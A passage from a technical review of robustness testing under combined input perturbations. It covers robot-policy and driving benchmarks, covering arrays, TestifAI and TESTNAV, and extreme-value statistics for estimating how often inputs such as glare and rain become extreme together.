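*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports much larger drops. Its benchmark has 42 types of perturbation, some present from the start of a run and others beginning partway through. The paper tests five policies on 20 combinations of two or three perturbations, using eight tasks held out from the benchmark's training set.

Three of the combinations cut success to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although each of their perturbations alone left it between 69.6% and 99.2%. All three include a changed opening, meaning a different shape of object or container and a different alignment for inserting one into the other. The other perturbations are a new object colour, a new table texture, and unequal delays in the commands to the arm and the gripper.

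The benchmark's own measure subtracts the success rate under the most damaging single perturbation from the rate under the combination. The researchers warn that a negative value does not establish an interaction, because separate failures also accumulate. If the failures are independent, the expected success rate under the combination is the product of the rates under each perturbation alone. Each cell below gives that product, followed by the observed rate.

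| Policy | Opening and colour | Opening and delays | Opening, texture and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.6% → 12.5% | 48.4% → 12.5% | 45.2% → 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 64.8% → 12.5% | 58.7% → 12.1% | 55.3% → 12.9% |
| Anchor-Align | 62.9% → 10.0% | 57.7% → 11.3% | 50.7% → 11.7% |
| FastWAM | 73.2% → 9.2% | 67.2% → 11.7% | 59.3% → 10.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86.8% → 12.9% | 71.5% → 11.7% | 69.1% → 12.1% |

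Independent failure explains only part of the drop in every cell, and very little of it for Cosmos Policy with a new colour. Cosmos Policy fails 12.5% of runs with the changed opening alone and 0.8% with the new colour alone. If the two changes never broke the same run, they would account for at most 13.3% of runs failing, but 87.1% fail when both are applied. If the single and combined runs used the same settings, the difference must be emergent failure.

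That condition may not hold. A policy that always solves one of the eight tasks and never solves the other seven scores 12.5%, and five quite different policies all score close to that in all three combinations. The changed opening may leave policies able to solve only one task once anything else changes. Alternatively, combining it with another perturbation may have made seven of the tasks impossible, or much harder than intended. The researchers put their perturbed tasks through six rounds of human review, but the count of reviewed tasks appears to leave out the combinations: it is 335, one short of the 336 that come from applying 42 single perturbations to eight tasks. Success rates for each task would help show which explanation is right.

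Other results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* go in the opposite direction. When an object blocks the place where the robot should put its load, the five policies succeed 15.3% to 21.4% of the time. When the arm's joints are also suddenly displaced, they succeed 60.0% to 80.8% of the time. The displacement might help by delaying the arm, since four of the five policies in a separate experiment succeeded in 89% or more of blocked runs if they paused. But OpenVLA-OFT also goes from 38.3% when the camera moves during the task to 81.3% when the camera moves and the scene contains a lookalike object and a new table texture. It is hard to see why those two additions would help. It seems more likely that the single and combined runs used different settings, and if so, the settings may differ for the changed opening too.

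Adding a second perturbation does not usually make performance collapse. With the object resized and the table texture changed together, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 82.5%, close to the 84.7% obtained by multiplying its success rates under each change alone. A tester who tries only a few pairs can therefore easily miss the harmful ones.

### Comparing pairs without matched cases

An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measured pairs more systematically. It tested OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of perturbation, alone and in all 15 pairs, over 2,000 trials. It defines a "compositionality gap" as the covariance between the presence of one perturbation and the presence of another among successful runs.

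The definition becomes easier to interpret with some algebra. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither perturbation, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, and s₁₁ the rate with both. The gap then simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

Δ is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, meaning each perturbation removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. In the main results, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time without perturbations, 59.7% with a changed camera view and 76.7% with sensor noise. Without interaction, we would expect it to succeed 47.2% of the time with both. If the true figure were 30%, Δ would be only −0.024, so Δ can be small even when the loss is large.

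Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps, meaning that pairs did worse than this rule predicts. They attribute the gaps to entanglement in what the model has learned, but success rates alone cannot show that, or even that any failure was emergent. If two perturbations each break a different quarter of the cases and never interact, the pair succeeds 50% of the time instead of the predicted 56.25%, which also produces a negative gap. Telling the two explanations apart requires S_conj, and therefore matched cases.

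The two studies' results for OpenVLA-OFT also seem to conflict. Sawada and Kasahara found that D was positive for this policy at every severity, so at the middle level, where I was close to zero, the combined condition did better than the product of the single rates. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. OpenVLA-OFT fails 3.3% of unperturbed LIBERO runs, and S_indep includes those failures six times. If all six perturbations were harmless, the product would be 81.8%, although the policy would still succeed 96.7% of the time. Dividing by the unperturbed rate, as the compositionality gap effectively does, avoids this. The studies also use different perturbations and strengths, and two perturbations may not interact the way six do.

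### Cameras and lidar degraded together

Outside robotics, the closest experiments concern self-driving cars that combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied 16 kinds of corruption to a standard driving dataset, nuScenes, at three severities. Six pair a camera fault with a lidar fault, five affect only one sensor, and five, including fog and snow, have a single cause that disturbs both sensors.

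They tested six models that detect objects in three dimensions. Losing some camera views, some video frames, or part of the lidar's returns each had little effect on its own. Losing lidar returns together with either camera views or video frames substantially worsened detection. The tests used nominally severe faults, removing two, four or five camera views and dropping 75%, 85% or 95% of the affected lidar readings.

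Redundancy can explain why a model withstands single faults but fails when they are combined. A model with a camera and a lidar can rely on either one when the other fails, but it has no backup when both fail. Because this interaction follows from the system's design, a tester can look for it by identifying which inputs substitute for one another. The same reasoning suggests that single-sensor tests will be most reassuring in the systems where a joint fault does the most additional harm.

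Averaged over all 16 corruptions, CMT kept 67.2% of its clean detection score, IS-Fusion, which had the best clean score, kept 62.1%, and BEVFusion kept 54.9%. These averages mix single and joint faults, so they cannot show which model performs best when both sensors fail.

The pattern was also different for models that build detailed road maps. Hao and colleagues tested four of them, and increasing the loss of lidar returns had a negligible effect on all four. The damaging pairs combined a camera fault with either fewer laser beams or interference between lidar units. Snow, which affects both sensors, cut the mapping scores from between 62.5 and 74.3 on clean data to between 19 and 24. But the benchmark does not test snow on the camera or the lidar alone, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from each sensor and how much from their interaction.

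Other researchers have used similar designs. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13 corruptions: two affect only the camera, two affect only the lidar, and nine affect both. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests corruptions of each sensor separately, then snow, fog and motion blur in both. Its design allows a comparison of fog on one sensor with fog on both, which MSC-Bench lacks for snow.

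In the joint condition, however, both sensors always receive the same severity, which in copula terms is perfect positive dependence. This is reasonable for fog, which surrounds the whole car, but it excludes cases such as thick dirt on the camera with a nearly clean lidar. None of these driving studies reports emergent failures case by case, so compensated successes could be offsetting some of the damage in their averages, as they did for OpenVLA-OFT.

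### What preset combinations leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the combinations in advance. LIBERO-CTRL always applies six perturbations together, although six axes allow 57 different combinations of two or more. Sawada and Kasahara point out that their design cannot identify which smaller combination caused a failure. Testing every combination would multiply the number of test runs, so tools such as TESTNAV search among them instead.

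The settings within each combination are fixed too. Each axis has ten presets per severity, and the first camera preset always appears with the first lighting preset, the first starting pose and so on, so only ten of the million possible joint settings are tested. None of the ten has a known frequency in a real kitchen or warehouse, and r = 8 is a distance on the researchers' scale, not a quantile of any measured distribution.

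Any estimate of risk depends on how often combined conditions occur. VLA-JEPA's emergent failure rate at the middle severity is 22.75%. If a robot met comparable combined conditions in one run out of ten, they would cause about 22,750 emergent failures per million runs, compared with about 23 if it met them in one run out of 10,000. The experiment doesn't show which frequency is more realistic, because the combined condition makes up one in seven perturbed runs by design.

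## Searching combinations of perturbations on a limited budget

The computing time needed to test every combination of perturbations grows quickly as types are added. With n types at ℓ levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are ℓⁿ configurations. Four types at six levels give 6⁴ = 1,296, and a fifth raises that to 7,776. Each configuration requires running the model on the whole test set again. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used about 47 hours of computing to test 216 configurations on a sentence-comparison task. At that rate, 1,296 configurations would take nearly 12 days.

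A tester who cannot run every configuration can run a small subset that still covers every pair of levels, predict the results of the untested configurations, or search for the most damaging ones.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial interaction testing comes from ordinary software testing. It assumes that most failures depend on only two or three settings. If so, the test set needs to include every pair (or triple) of values from different settings, but it doesn't need every full combination. A table of tests with this property is called a covering array.

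Suppose a tester has four perturbations, each at three levels. The full grid has 3⁴ = 81 tests, but these nine cover every pair:

| Test | Glare | Rain | Fog | Lens dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | mild | mild | severe |
| 3 | none | severe | severe | mild |
| 4 | mild | none | mild | mild |
| 5 | mild | mild | severe | none |
| 6 | mild | severe | none | severe |
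| 7 | severe | none | severe | severe |
| 8 | severe | mild | none | mild |
| 9 | severe | severe | mild | none |

Every pair of columns contains each of the nine combinations of levels exactly once. Four columns form six pairs, so there are 6 × 9 = 54 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, so at least nine tests are needed.

The array covers only 36 of the 108 possible triples (combinations of three levels). Severe glare, fog and lens dirt occur together in test 7, but severe glare, rain and fog never do, and no test makes all four severe. Covering every triple takes 27 tests, a third of the full grid.

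The assumption that failures depend on only a few settings is plausible for a software bug, which two particular settings might trigger. A neural network can also fail because several mild perturbations add up, and tests that cover every pair of settings are not guaranteed to find such a failure. NIST cites some encouraging evidence from driving systems, a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering every triple of settings found all the listed types of fault, while search-based and random testing did not always do so.

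### Early uses on neural networks

In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. They used 19 road images and seven types of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, at ten strengths each. For each image, they first tried all 70 changes separately and kept only those that moved every network's predicted angle by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 (25° left) to +1 (25° right). They then built an array covering every pair of the remaining changes.

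For one image, the array had 121 tests. The network called Autumn gave an inconsistent angle on 29 of them, and Chauffeur on 95. Since each change had passed by itself, these are emergent failures in individual cases. (The design cannot find compensated successes, because it discards every change that fails singly.)

These failures are weaker evidence of interaction than they look. Two changes that each move the steering angle by 0.08 in the same direction can fail the test without interacting, because their effects add up to 0.16, and a test can combine up to seven changes. Raising the allowed difference to 0.2 removed many failures, although Chauffeur still failed more than a quarter of the tests for some images. Rotating or shifting an image may also change the correct angle, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge.

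It is also unclear how much the array itself contributed. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) found that their tests usually activated more of a network's neurons than tests from an earlier tool, DeepTest. But activating more neurons does not necessarily mean finding more failures, and the researchers left the comparison with random combinations to future work.

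*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hand-picked changes with features that a generative model learns. Its variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Training pushes the numbers towards independent standard normal distributions. For handwritten digits, nine numbers capture variation such as slant and stroke thickness. The method divides each number's range into 20 equally likely intervals and covers every combination of intervals for any three of the numbers. This took about 14,700 tests, whereas covering every combination for all nine numbers would take 20⁹, or 512 billion.

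This produces joint extremes in a limited sense. The top interval starts near the 95% quantile, so for any three of the nine numbers, at least one case has all three above that quantile. With independent draws, a given three would all exceed it in one case in 8,000.

CIT4DNN can also restrict the array to rare images, whose points lie unusually far from or unusually close to the centre of the nine-dimensional space. In the rarest region tested, which holds about 0.01% of the probability, 1.5 billion random draws covered 88% of the triples for digits in an hour. The array covered all of them in 74 seconds with about 16,100 tests. Two digit classifiers disagreed on 19.6% of these rare images, compared with 5.2% of images from the central 99%. For simulated driving images the rate stayed at 6.0%, so rarer images do not always produce more faults.

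Disagreement between two models is a rough measure of failure. It misses mistakes that both models make, and it counts images that nobody could read as failures. A rare input is also not necessarily jointly extreme, since a single very large coordinate can put it far from the centre. Testers cannot directly request a combination such as glare with rain, because the learned variables are not labelled.

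### Predicting the untested combinations

TestifAI keeps named perturbations and runs only the simpler configurations. Three perturbations at six levels each give 216 configurations, of which one has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI runs the 91 configurations with at most two perturbations and predicts the other 125.

TestifAI trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, to predict the tested model's accuracy at any combination of severity levels. Each training example contains the severity levels and whether the tested model got one input right. This method allows for interactions between perturbations, whereas multiplying the single-perturbation accuracies would assume that perturbations act independently.

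Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks:

| Task | Tested model | Perturbations | Inferences saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | brightness, zoom, motion blur | 72.7% |
| Small photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 61.6% |
| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | translation, scale, contrast | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | darkening, codec errors, Gaussian blur | 83% |
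| Matching questions | RoBERTa | synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 58% |

Skipping the 125 three-perturbation configurations saves 58% of inferences, where an inference is one run of the tested model on one input. The remaining savings come from stopping a configuration early once its accuracy changes little from one batch of 100 inputs to the next. The paper gives the total savings as 60–80%.

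It also reports an aggregate error below 7%. This is the difference between predicted and true accuracy after averaging over a group of configurations. Arif and colleagues could check it because they had run all 216 configurations. But the error reached 10.9 percentage points for the 27 configurations with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, which are the closest in the experiment to a joint extreme. TestifAI had run none of these 27.

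Errors for individual configurations can be larger than the average. More than 90% of predictions were within 10 points, but this includes the 91 configurations used to train the forest. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to one in six of those predictions could be off by more than 10 points.

A random forest also cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data, because each tree predicts by averaging outcomes it has already seen. If the lowest accuracy in that data is 40%, from the worst pair, the forest will predict at least 40% for every triple, even one where the tested model's true accuracy is 5%. This is harmless when some pair already drives accuracy close to zero, but if the model handles pairs well and fails badly on triples, the forest will overestimate its accuracy on triples.

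Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI can go wrong when three perturbations interact in ways that pairs do not reveal. They recommend using a small part of the budget to test triples if a tester suspects this. Still, for a given number of tests, starting with the simplest configurations gave more accurate predictions than choosing at random. With four perturbations, TestifAI needs to run only 171 of the 1,296 configurations, and its average error was similar.

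### Accurate averages and failures in individual cases

The robot-arm experiments appear to contradict these results. When Sawada and Kasahara combined their perturbations, the outcome changed in up to a third of cases, yet TestifAI predicts accuracy under combined perturbations fairly well from simpler tests.

Both can be true, because TestifAI predicts how many inputs a model gets right, while emergent failures depend on which ones it gets right. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, the changes in each direction almost cancelled out, so a forecast of the success rate could have been nearly perfect and still missed all 109 emergent failures. TestifAI's forest cannot predict such changes because its training examples record the severity levels but not the specific image or sentence.

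TestifAI's task is also easier than predicting from single perturbations alone, because it runs every pair and its data therefore already include any interaction between two perturbations. Its predictions can miss only effects that first appear with a third perturbation. LIBERO-CTRL went straight from one perturbation to six, so we can't tell whether pairs would have predicted the 11-point shortfall it found for VLA-JEPA. Robot arms may also be harder to predict than classifiers, since an early mistake changes the inputs the arm receives afterwards.

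A direct comparison would take little extra compute, because Arif and colleagues already ran every input under every configuration to check their predictions. If they kept the individual outcomes, they could count emergent failures without running the models again. A tester needs only an average to compare two models or estimate how many errors to expect, but needs the individual cases to find out why a model misses a particular stop sign in fog and glare.

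### Searching for damage that leaves the input recognisable

*TESTNAV*, by the same four researchers, searches for the most informative configurations instead of estimating all of them. It scores each configuration on two objectives, performance loss and input fidelity. Performance loss is the drop in the model's accuracy (or an equivalent score) from clean to perturbed inputs, with any improvement counted as zero. Input fidelity measures how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals.

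The two usually pull in opposite directions, so there is no single best configuration. Suppose configuration A costs the model 30 points at a fidelity of 0.8, and B costs it 25 points at 0.7. A is better on both counts, so B can be dropped. But if C costs 50 points at a fidelity of 0.4, neither A nor C beats the other. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats in this way, and these are the ones TESTNAV tries to find. Its evolutionary search, NSGA-II, works as follows:

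1. Choose 110 configurations at random and score them.
2. Create new ones by mixing the severity levels of existing configurations and making random changes, rounding to valid levels.
3. Run the model on any configuration that is new.
4. Rank old and new configurations together and keep the best 110, favouring less crowded parts of the trade-off when there are too many good ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

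To check the search, the researchers ran all 1,296 configurations on four benchmarks: photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, question pairs from Quora, and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The true front had between 12 and 30 members, depending on the benchmark and the fidelity measure, and each member used one to four perturbations.

*TESTNAV* found complete fronts up to 2.15 times sooner than the rival methods that also found them. But to find fronts of at most 30 configurations, it had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of the 1,296 in the space, or about 460 to 1,160. At the upper end, that saves little over running them all. A tester with a new model also couldn't be certain the front was complete without running every configuration.

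TESTNAV's advantage over simpler searches was also uneven. The paper compares how quickly each method builds up the front in eight combinations of benchmark and fidelity measure. TESTNAV came first in three, a greedy search in three and an ordinary genetic algorithm in two. The researchers chose TESTNAV's settings using the same benchmarks, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

A version that searched only for high fidelity, without using the model's failures, scored close to the full method, and higher in at least one case. This suggests that mild changes make up much of the front, so a tester who cares about severe joint extremes may want only one end of it.

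### What input fidelity measures

Fidelity is useful for discarding inputs that are too damaged to have a recoverable answer, and it does this better than adding up severity levels. Arif and colleagues show two versions of a driving scene with the same total severity, but the one with four perturbations looks valid while the one with three does not.

However, the result depends on the fidelity measure. On Tiny-ImageNet, two measures each gave a front of 27 configurations, but four configurations on one front combined three perturbations, compared with 14 on the other. Arif and colleagues also found pairs of images that scored equally on one measure even though only one image in each pair was identifiable.

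Even a perfect measure of resemblance would be a poor proxy for plausibility. Thick fog has low fidelity because it makes a road look very different from the same road on a clear day, but it is common on some coasts. A slight colour shift combined with slight pixelation has high fidelity, even though a particular camera may never produce it. Ranking by fidelity therefore tends to place severe weather low on the list, however often it occurs.

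### Why these methods cannot give a failure probability

The probability of failure over a set of configurations is the sum of p(σ) × (1 − r(σ)), where σ is a configuration, p(σ) is how often it occurs in use, and r(σ) is the model's accuracy under it. The methods above provide information about r(σ), but none measures p(σ).

TestifAI's aggregate score is a plain average over 216 configurations, so the 27 most severe get 12.5% of the weight. Suppose a model fails on 80% of inputs in that group and on 2% elsewhere. The plain average is then an 11.75% failure rate. If the severe group accounts for 0.1% of road frames, the true rate is about 2.1%, and if it accounts for 30%, the true rate is 25.4%.

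A covering array has the same problem, since it includes every pair, however rare. CIT4DNN's 19.6% disagreement rate does not estimate the rate even within the rare region it tests, because the array spreads its tests to cover triples instead of sampling in proportion to probability. TESTNAV searches for damaging configurations, so the share of failures among those it evaluates mostly reflects how well the search works.

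Weighting the conditions helps. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) does this for driving scenarios, but it assumes that the environmental conditions are largely independent. Separate weights for glare and rain cannot show that the two occur together 25 times as often as independence would predict. A tester could combine TestifAI's predicted accuracies with realistic probabilities to get a weighted estimate, but those probabilities have to come from measurements of the conditions.

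## Measuring how often inputs become extreme together

To find out how often glare and heavy rain coincide, a tester needs a log of both from the conditions in which the system will run. The methods for analysing such a log come from statistics. The published examples below apply them to share prices, weather and river flow, but the arithmetic is the same for inputs to an AI system.

### From a log to an estimate of χ(u)

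The tester first chooses the inputs and decides which end of each is harmful. For a camera, the harmful ends might be high glare, heavy rain and low light. Heavy rain probably comes with darkness more often than with bright light, so the tester needs a separate estimate for each end of the light scale.

The next step is to replace every reading with its rank. In a log of 10,000 records, the strongest glare gets rank 10,000 and the weakest gets rank 1. Dividing the ranks by 10,000 gives approximate percentiles, so only the copula is left to estimate.

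The tester then picks a threshold and counts the records that exceed it. At the 99% quantile, 100 records exceed the threshold for glare and 100 exceed it for rain. If 25 records exceed both, the estimate of χ(0.99) is 25/100, or 0.25. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* gives an equivalent formula based on the records with at least one extreme. Here 100 + 100 − 25 = 175 records, or 1.75% of the log, have at least one extreme, and 1% exceed each threshold, so the estimate is again 2 − 1.75%/1% = 0.25.

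Treating the 100 extreme-glare records as independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/100) = 0.043 and a rough 95% interval from 0.165 to 0.335. This calculation does not account for the thresholds coming from the same data. Garcin and Nicolas (2021), in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, derive a variance that does. If χ(u) is steady near the threshold, their formula gives a standard error of 0.041 and an interval from 0.17 to 0.33. The correction makes little difference here, and the interval is still wide enough that a million frames could contain anywhere from 1,700 to 3,300 joint extremes.

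At the 99.9% quantile, each input has only ten exceedances. If χ(0.999) is still 0.25, we would expect two or three joint exceedances, with a 5.6% chance of seeing none (0.75¹⁰). With two joint exceedances out of ten, an exact binomial interval runs from 0.03 to 0.56. Getting back to 100 exceedances per input would take 100,000 records.

### Judging whether the curve levels off

The tester repeats the count at many thresholds and plots the estimates against u, with an interval at each point. The `chiplot` function in the R package evd does this with approximate standard errors, according to *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022).

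The table shows the true values of χ(u) for two invented pairs of inputs. The first pair follows a standard asymptotically dependent model (a survival Clayton copula) with λ = 0.25. The second pair has λ = 0, and its χ(u) halves each time exceedances become ten times rarer. The last column gives the result of Garcin and Nicolas's formula for the first pair.

| Threshold | Exceedances per input in 10,000 records | χ(u), λ = 0.25 | χ(u), λ = 0 | Standard error |
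|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 95% quantile | 500 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| 99% quantile | 100 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.041 |
| 99.9% quantile | 10 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.129 |

At the 99% quantile, the estimates for the two pairs differ by less than one standard error, and at 99.9% there is too little data to separate them. The pairs differ visibly only in how far the estimates drop from 90% to 99%, which is 0.07 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. Any conclusion about the tail therefore depends mostly on records that are not very extreme. A smooth curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their records.

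The choice of threshold for estimating λ involves a tradeoff between bias and noise. For the first pair, estimates at the 90% quantile vary little but center on about 0.35 instead of the true value of 0.25. Estimates at the 99.9% quantile have almost no bias but are very noisy. The typical error, which combines bias and noise, is 0.10 at 90%, 0.05 at 99% and 0.13 at 99.9%.

The best threshold depends on the true copula, which the tester doesn't know. Garcin and Nicolas fit a copula to the extreme records and choose the threshold that would minimise the error if that copula were correct. In their simulations, this did about as well as an older method, the plateau-finding algorithm. For 10,000 records, that algorithm averages the estimates over 101 neighbouring ranks, then, starting in the tail, looks for the first run of 99 smoothed values that stays nearly flat. It reports the average of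 that run, or zero if it finds none. A slowly falling curve can look flat over such a short run, so the plot is still worth checking.

With less data, the best threshold may be surprisingly low. *Directional Dependence of Extreme Events* (2026) gives an example for a related measure with 1,000 records, in which the error is smallest when the estimate uses the most extreme 10%.

A tester who only needs the frequency of joint extremes at the 99% quantile can skip this problem, because χ(0.99) is itself the quantity they need. The limit λ matters when the test has to cover inputs more extreme than those in the data.

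### Measuring dependence when λ = 0

If the curve falls towards zero, λ says nothing about how quickly joint extremes die out. The residual tail dependence coefficient η, introduced by Ledford and Tawn in 1996, measures this. Their model is

P(both inputs exceed their u-quantiles) ≈ L × (1 − u)^(1/η),

where L changes so slowly with u that we can treat it as a constant. Dividing by 1 − u gives χ(u) ≈ L × (1 − u)^(1/η − 1).

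A tester can estimate η from how quickly joint exceedances become rarer as the threshold rises. The second pair has 500 joint exceedances at the 90% quantile and 25 at the 99% quantile. Joint exceedances therefore become 20 times rarer while single exceedances become ten times rarer, so 1/η = log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.30 and η ≈ 0.77.

| When single exceedances become 10 times rarer, joint ones become | η | Meaning |
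|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 1 | Asymptotic dependence, provided L does not shrink to zero |
| Between 10 and 100 times rarer | Between 0.5 and 1 | Positive association, but λ = 0 |
| 100 times rarer | 0.5 | Close to independence |
| More than 100 times rarer | Below 0.5 | Extremes tend to avoid each other |

For a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, η is (1 + ρ)/2. The first row needs the condition on L because λ can be zero even when η = 1, as *Modeling spatial extremes using normal mean-variance mixtures* (2021) points out.

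A proper estimate uses more than two thresholds. The tester rescales each reading to 1/(1 − percentile), as Jalalzai and colleagues do before training, and keeps the smaller of the two results, T. T is therefore large only when both inputs are extreme. For a frame with rescaled values of 100 and 1,000, T is 100. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest values of T by the (k + 1)th largest, then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios to estimate η.

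A formal test assumes η = 1 and rejects asymptotic dependence if the estimate of η is too low, but it needs a lot of data. With k = 100, χ at 0.25 and two inputs that behave alike, the formula in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* gives a cutoff of about 0.73 for rejection at the 5% level. The test would not reject at an estimate of 0.77, the true value for the second pair, so a failure to reject is poor evidence that λ is above zero.

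The same work applies the test to 729 weeks of share returns. The test never rejects asymptotic dependence for JP Morgan and Citibank and always rejects it for JP Morgan and IBM. For Citibank and IBM, the result depends on k. Fourteen years of weekly data did not settle the question for that pair, and some pairs of sensor readings will probably be just as hard to classify.

In *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026), the estimator of η cannot reach 1, so a confidence interval for η cannot be judged by whether it covers 1. The paper recommends looking at χ instead. Its bootstrap intervals for χ at the 50%, 70% and 80% quantiles covered the true value in 87% to 99% of simulated datasets, but none of those quantiles is extreme.

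Environmental inputs may often have λ = 0. In *Clustering of multivariate tail dependence using conditional methods*, O'Toole, Rohrbeck and Richards (2025) cite recent arguments that asymptotically dependent models are inappropriate for environmental data. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) reports that, for all three pairs in one dataset, estimates of χ(u) fell towards zero and estimates of η were far from one. η may therefore be the more useful measure for glare and rain.

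### Why correlation is a poor substitute

Correlation is easier to compute than χ(u), and many testers will already have it. But it averages over all records, and the most extreme 1% have limited influence on it.

Garcin and Nicolas's simulations include a bivariate normal distribution with λ = 0 and a bivariate t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails and λ = 0.20. Both have a correlation of 0.25. In 10,000 records, we would expect about four joint extremes at the 99% quantile from the normal distribution and 21 from the t-distribution. In a million records at the 99.9% quantile, we would expect about 10 and 200, respectively.

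The difference arises because a t-distributed pair is a normal pair multiplied by one shared random number. When that number is large, both values are likely to be far from average. A storm that disturbs every sensor at once could have a similar effect. Even at zero correlation, the same t-distribution has λ = 0.12, so a tester who found no correlation and drew the two inputs independently would miss most of the joint extremes.

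Rank correlation has the same weakness. χ(u) also can't detect asymmetry between two inputs, because its value is the same whichever input comes first. For example, heavy rain may nearly always wet the lens, but a wet lens can also come from a car wash. *Measuring Extreme Tail Association* (2026) proposes a rank-based coefficient for detecting this kind of asymmetry.

### Three or more inputs

Checking every pair is still not enough, because three inputs can be extreme together far more often than under independence even if λ = 0 for every pair. *Asymptotic independence in more than two dimensions and its implications on risk* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2025) gives a simple example. It takes two independent random numbers, sets a third equal to the smaller of the two, and assigns the three values to three inputs in random order. The third number exceeds a threshold only when the first two both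 do, so whenever any two inputs exceed the threshold, all three do. At the 99% quantile, each pair is extreme together in about 222 cases per million, only about twice the 100 expected under independence. All three inputs are extreme together in those same 222 cases, compared with one expected under independence.

This can also happen in a normal distribution. Suppose glare and rain have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with reflections on the lens. Every pair has λ = 0. But if glare and rain are both t standard deviations above average, the expected value for reflections is 2 × 0.85/(1 + 0.6) = 1.06 times t, which is also above the threshold. As t rises, reflections become almost certain to exceed the threshold too. If the correlations are instead 0.3 and 0.42, the multiple is only 0.65, and reflections become increasingly likely to stay below the threshold. Das and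 Fasen-Hartmann derive the exact condition a correlation matrix must meet to rule this pattern out.

Ten inputs form 1,013 groups of two or more, too many to inspect by hand. For two inputs, a plot of the angular distribution quickly shows how often they become extreme together. The tester rescales the readings as for T, keeps the records with the largest sums, and plots the first input's fraction of each sum. In the share-price data, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for JP Morgan and Citibank. For JP Morgan and IBM they cluster near 0 and 1, so in most of the extreme weeks only one of the two companies' shares had an exceptionally large loss.

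For larger groups, Chiapino, Sabourin and Segers (2018), in *Identifying groups of variables with the potential of being large simultaneously*, study CLEF, an algorithm that starts with small groups and adds one input at a time. For each candidate group, CLEF finds the records in which all the inputs, or all but one, are extreme, then calculates the share of those records in which every input is extreme. If 30 records have at least two of glare, rain and lens dirt beyond their thresholds, and 12 have all three, the share is 40%. CLEF keeps the group if the share is above a cut-off. Unlike the probability that every input is extreme, this share doesn't necessarily fall as a group grows, so the same cut-off can serve groups of any size.

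The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In one version, Chiapino and colleagues set it at 0.08, which for a pair corresponds to a χ of about 0.15. They also tried replacing it with a test of η = 1 for the whole group, and a version based on a Hill-type estimator was the most reliable in their simulations. An earlier algorithm, DAMEX, groups extreme records by which inputs are large and keeps the groups with enough records. It found no clear structure in French river-flow data because the records were scattered over too many groups.

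Both algorithms look for groups of inputs whose joint extremes remain a steady fraction of single ones, so they would miss the example with the smaller of two numbers. CLEF would drop each pair at the start because the pair's share is only about 1%, so it would never check the group of three. A tester worried about a particular group of three should count its joint exceedances directly.

Statisticians are still improving these methods. Mourahib, Kiriliouk and Segers (2025), in *A penalized least-squares estimator for extreme-value models with multiple extreme directions*, add a penalty to the model fit to help identify which groups of inputs become extreme together. *Statistical inference for extremal directions in high-dimensional spaces* (2026) deals with large numbers of inputs.

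### How the measurement goes wrong

The intervals above are calculated as if records were independent, but consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames per second, 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes, and all 25 joint extremes could come from one second of driving. If extreme frames come in runs of about ten, the 100 exceedances contain roughly as much information as ten independent ones, and the interval for χ(0.99) extends from about 0 to 0.5. The tester can estimate how long these runs last by calculating how often an input is extreme given that it was extreme m frames earlier. Resampling whole drives or storms instead of single frames gives an interval that accounts for the runs.

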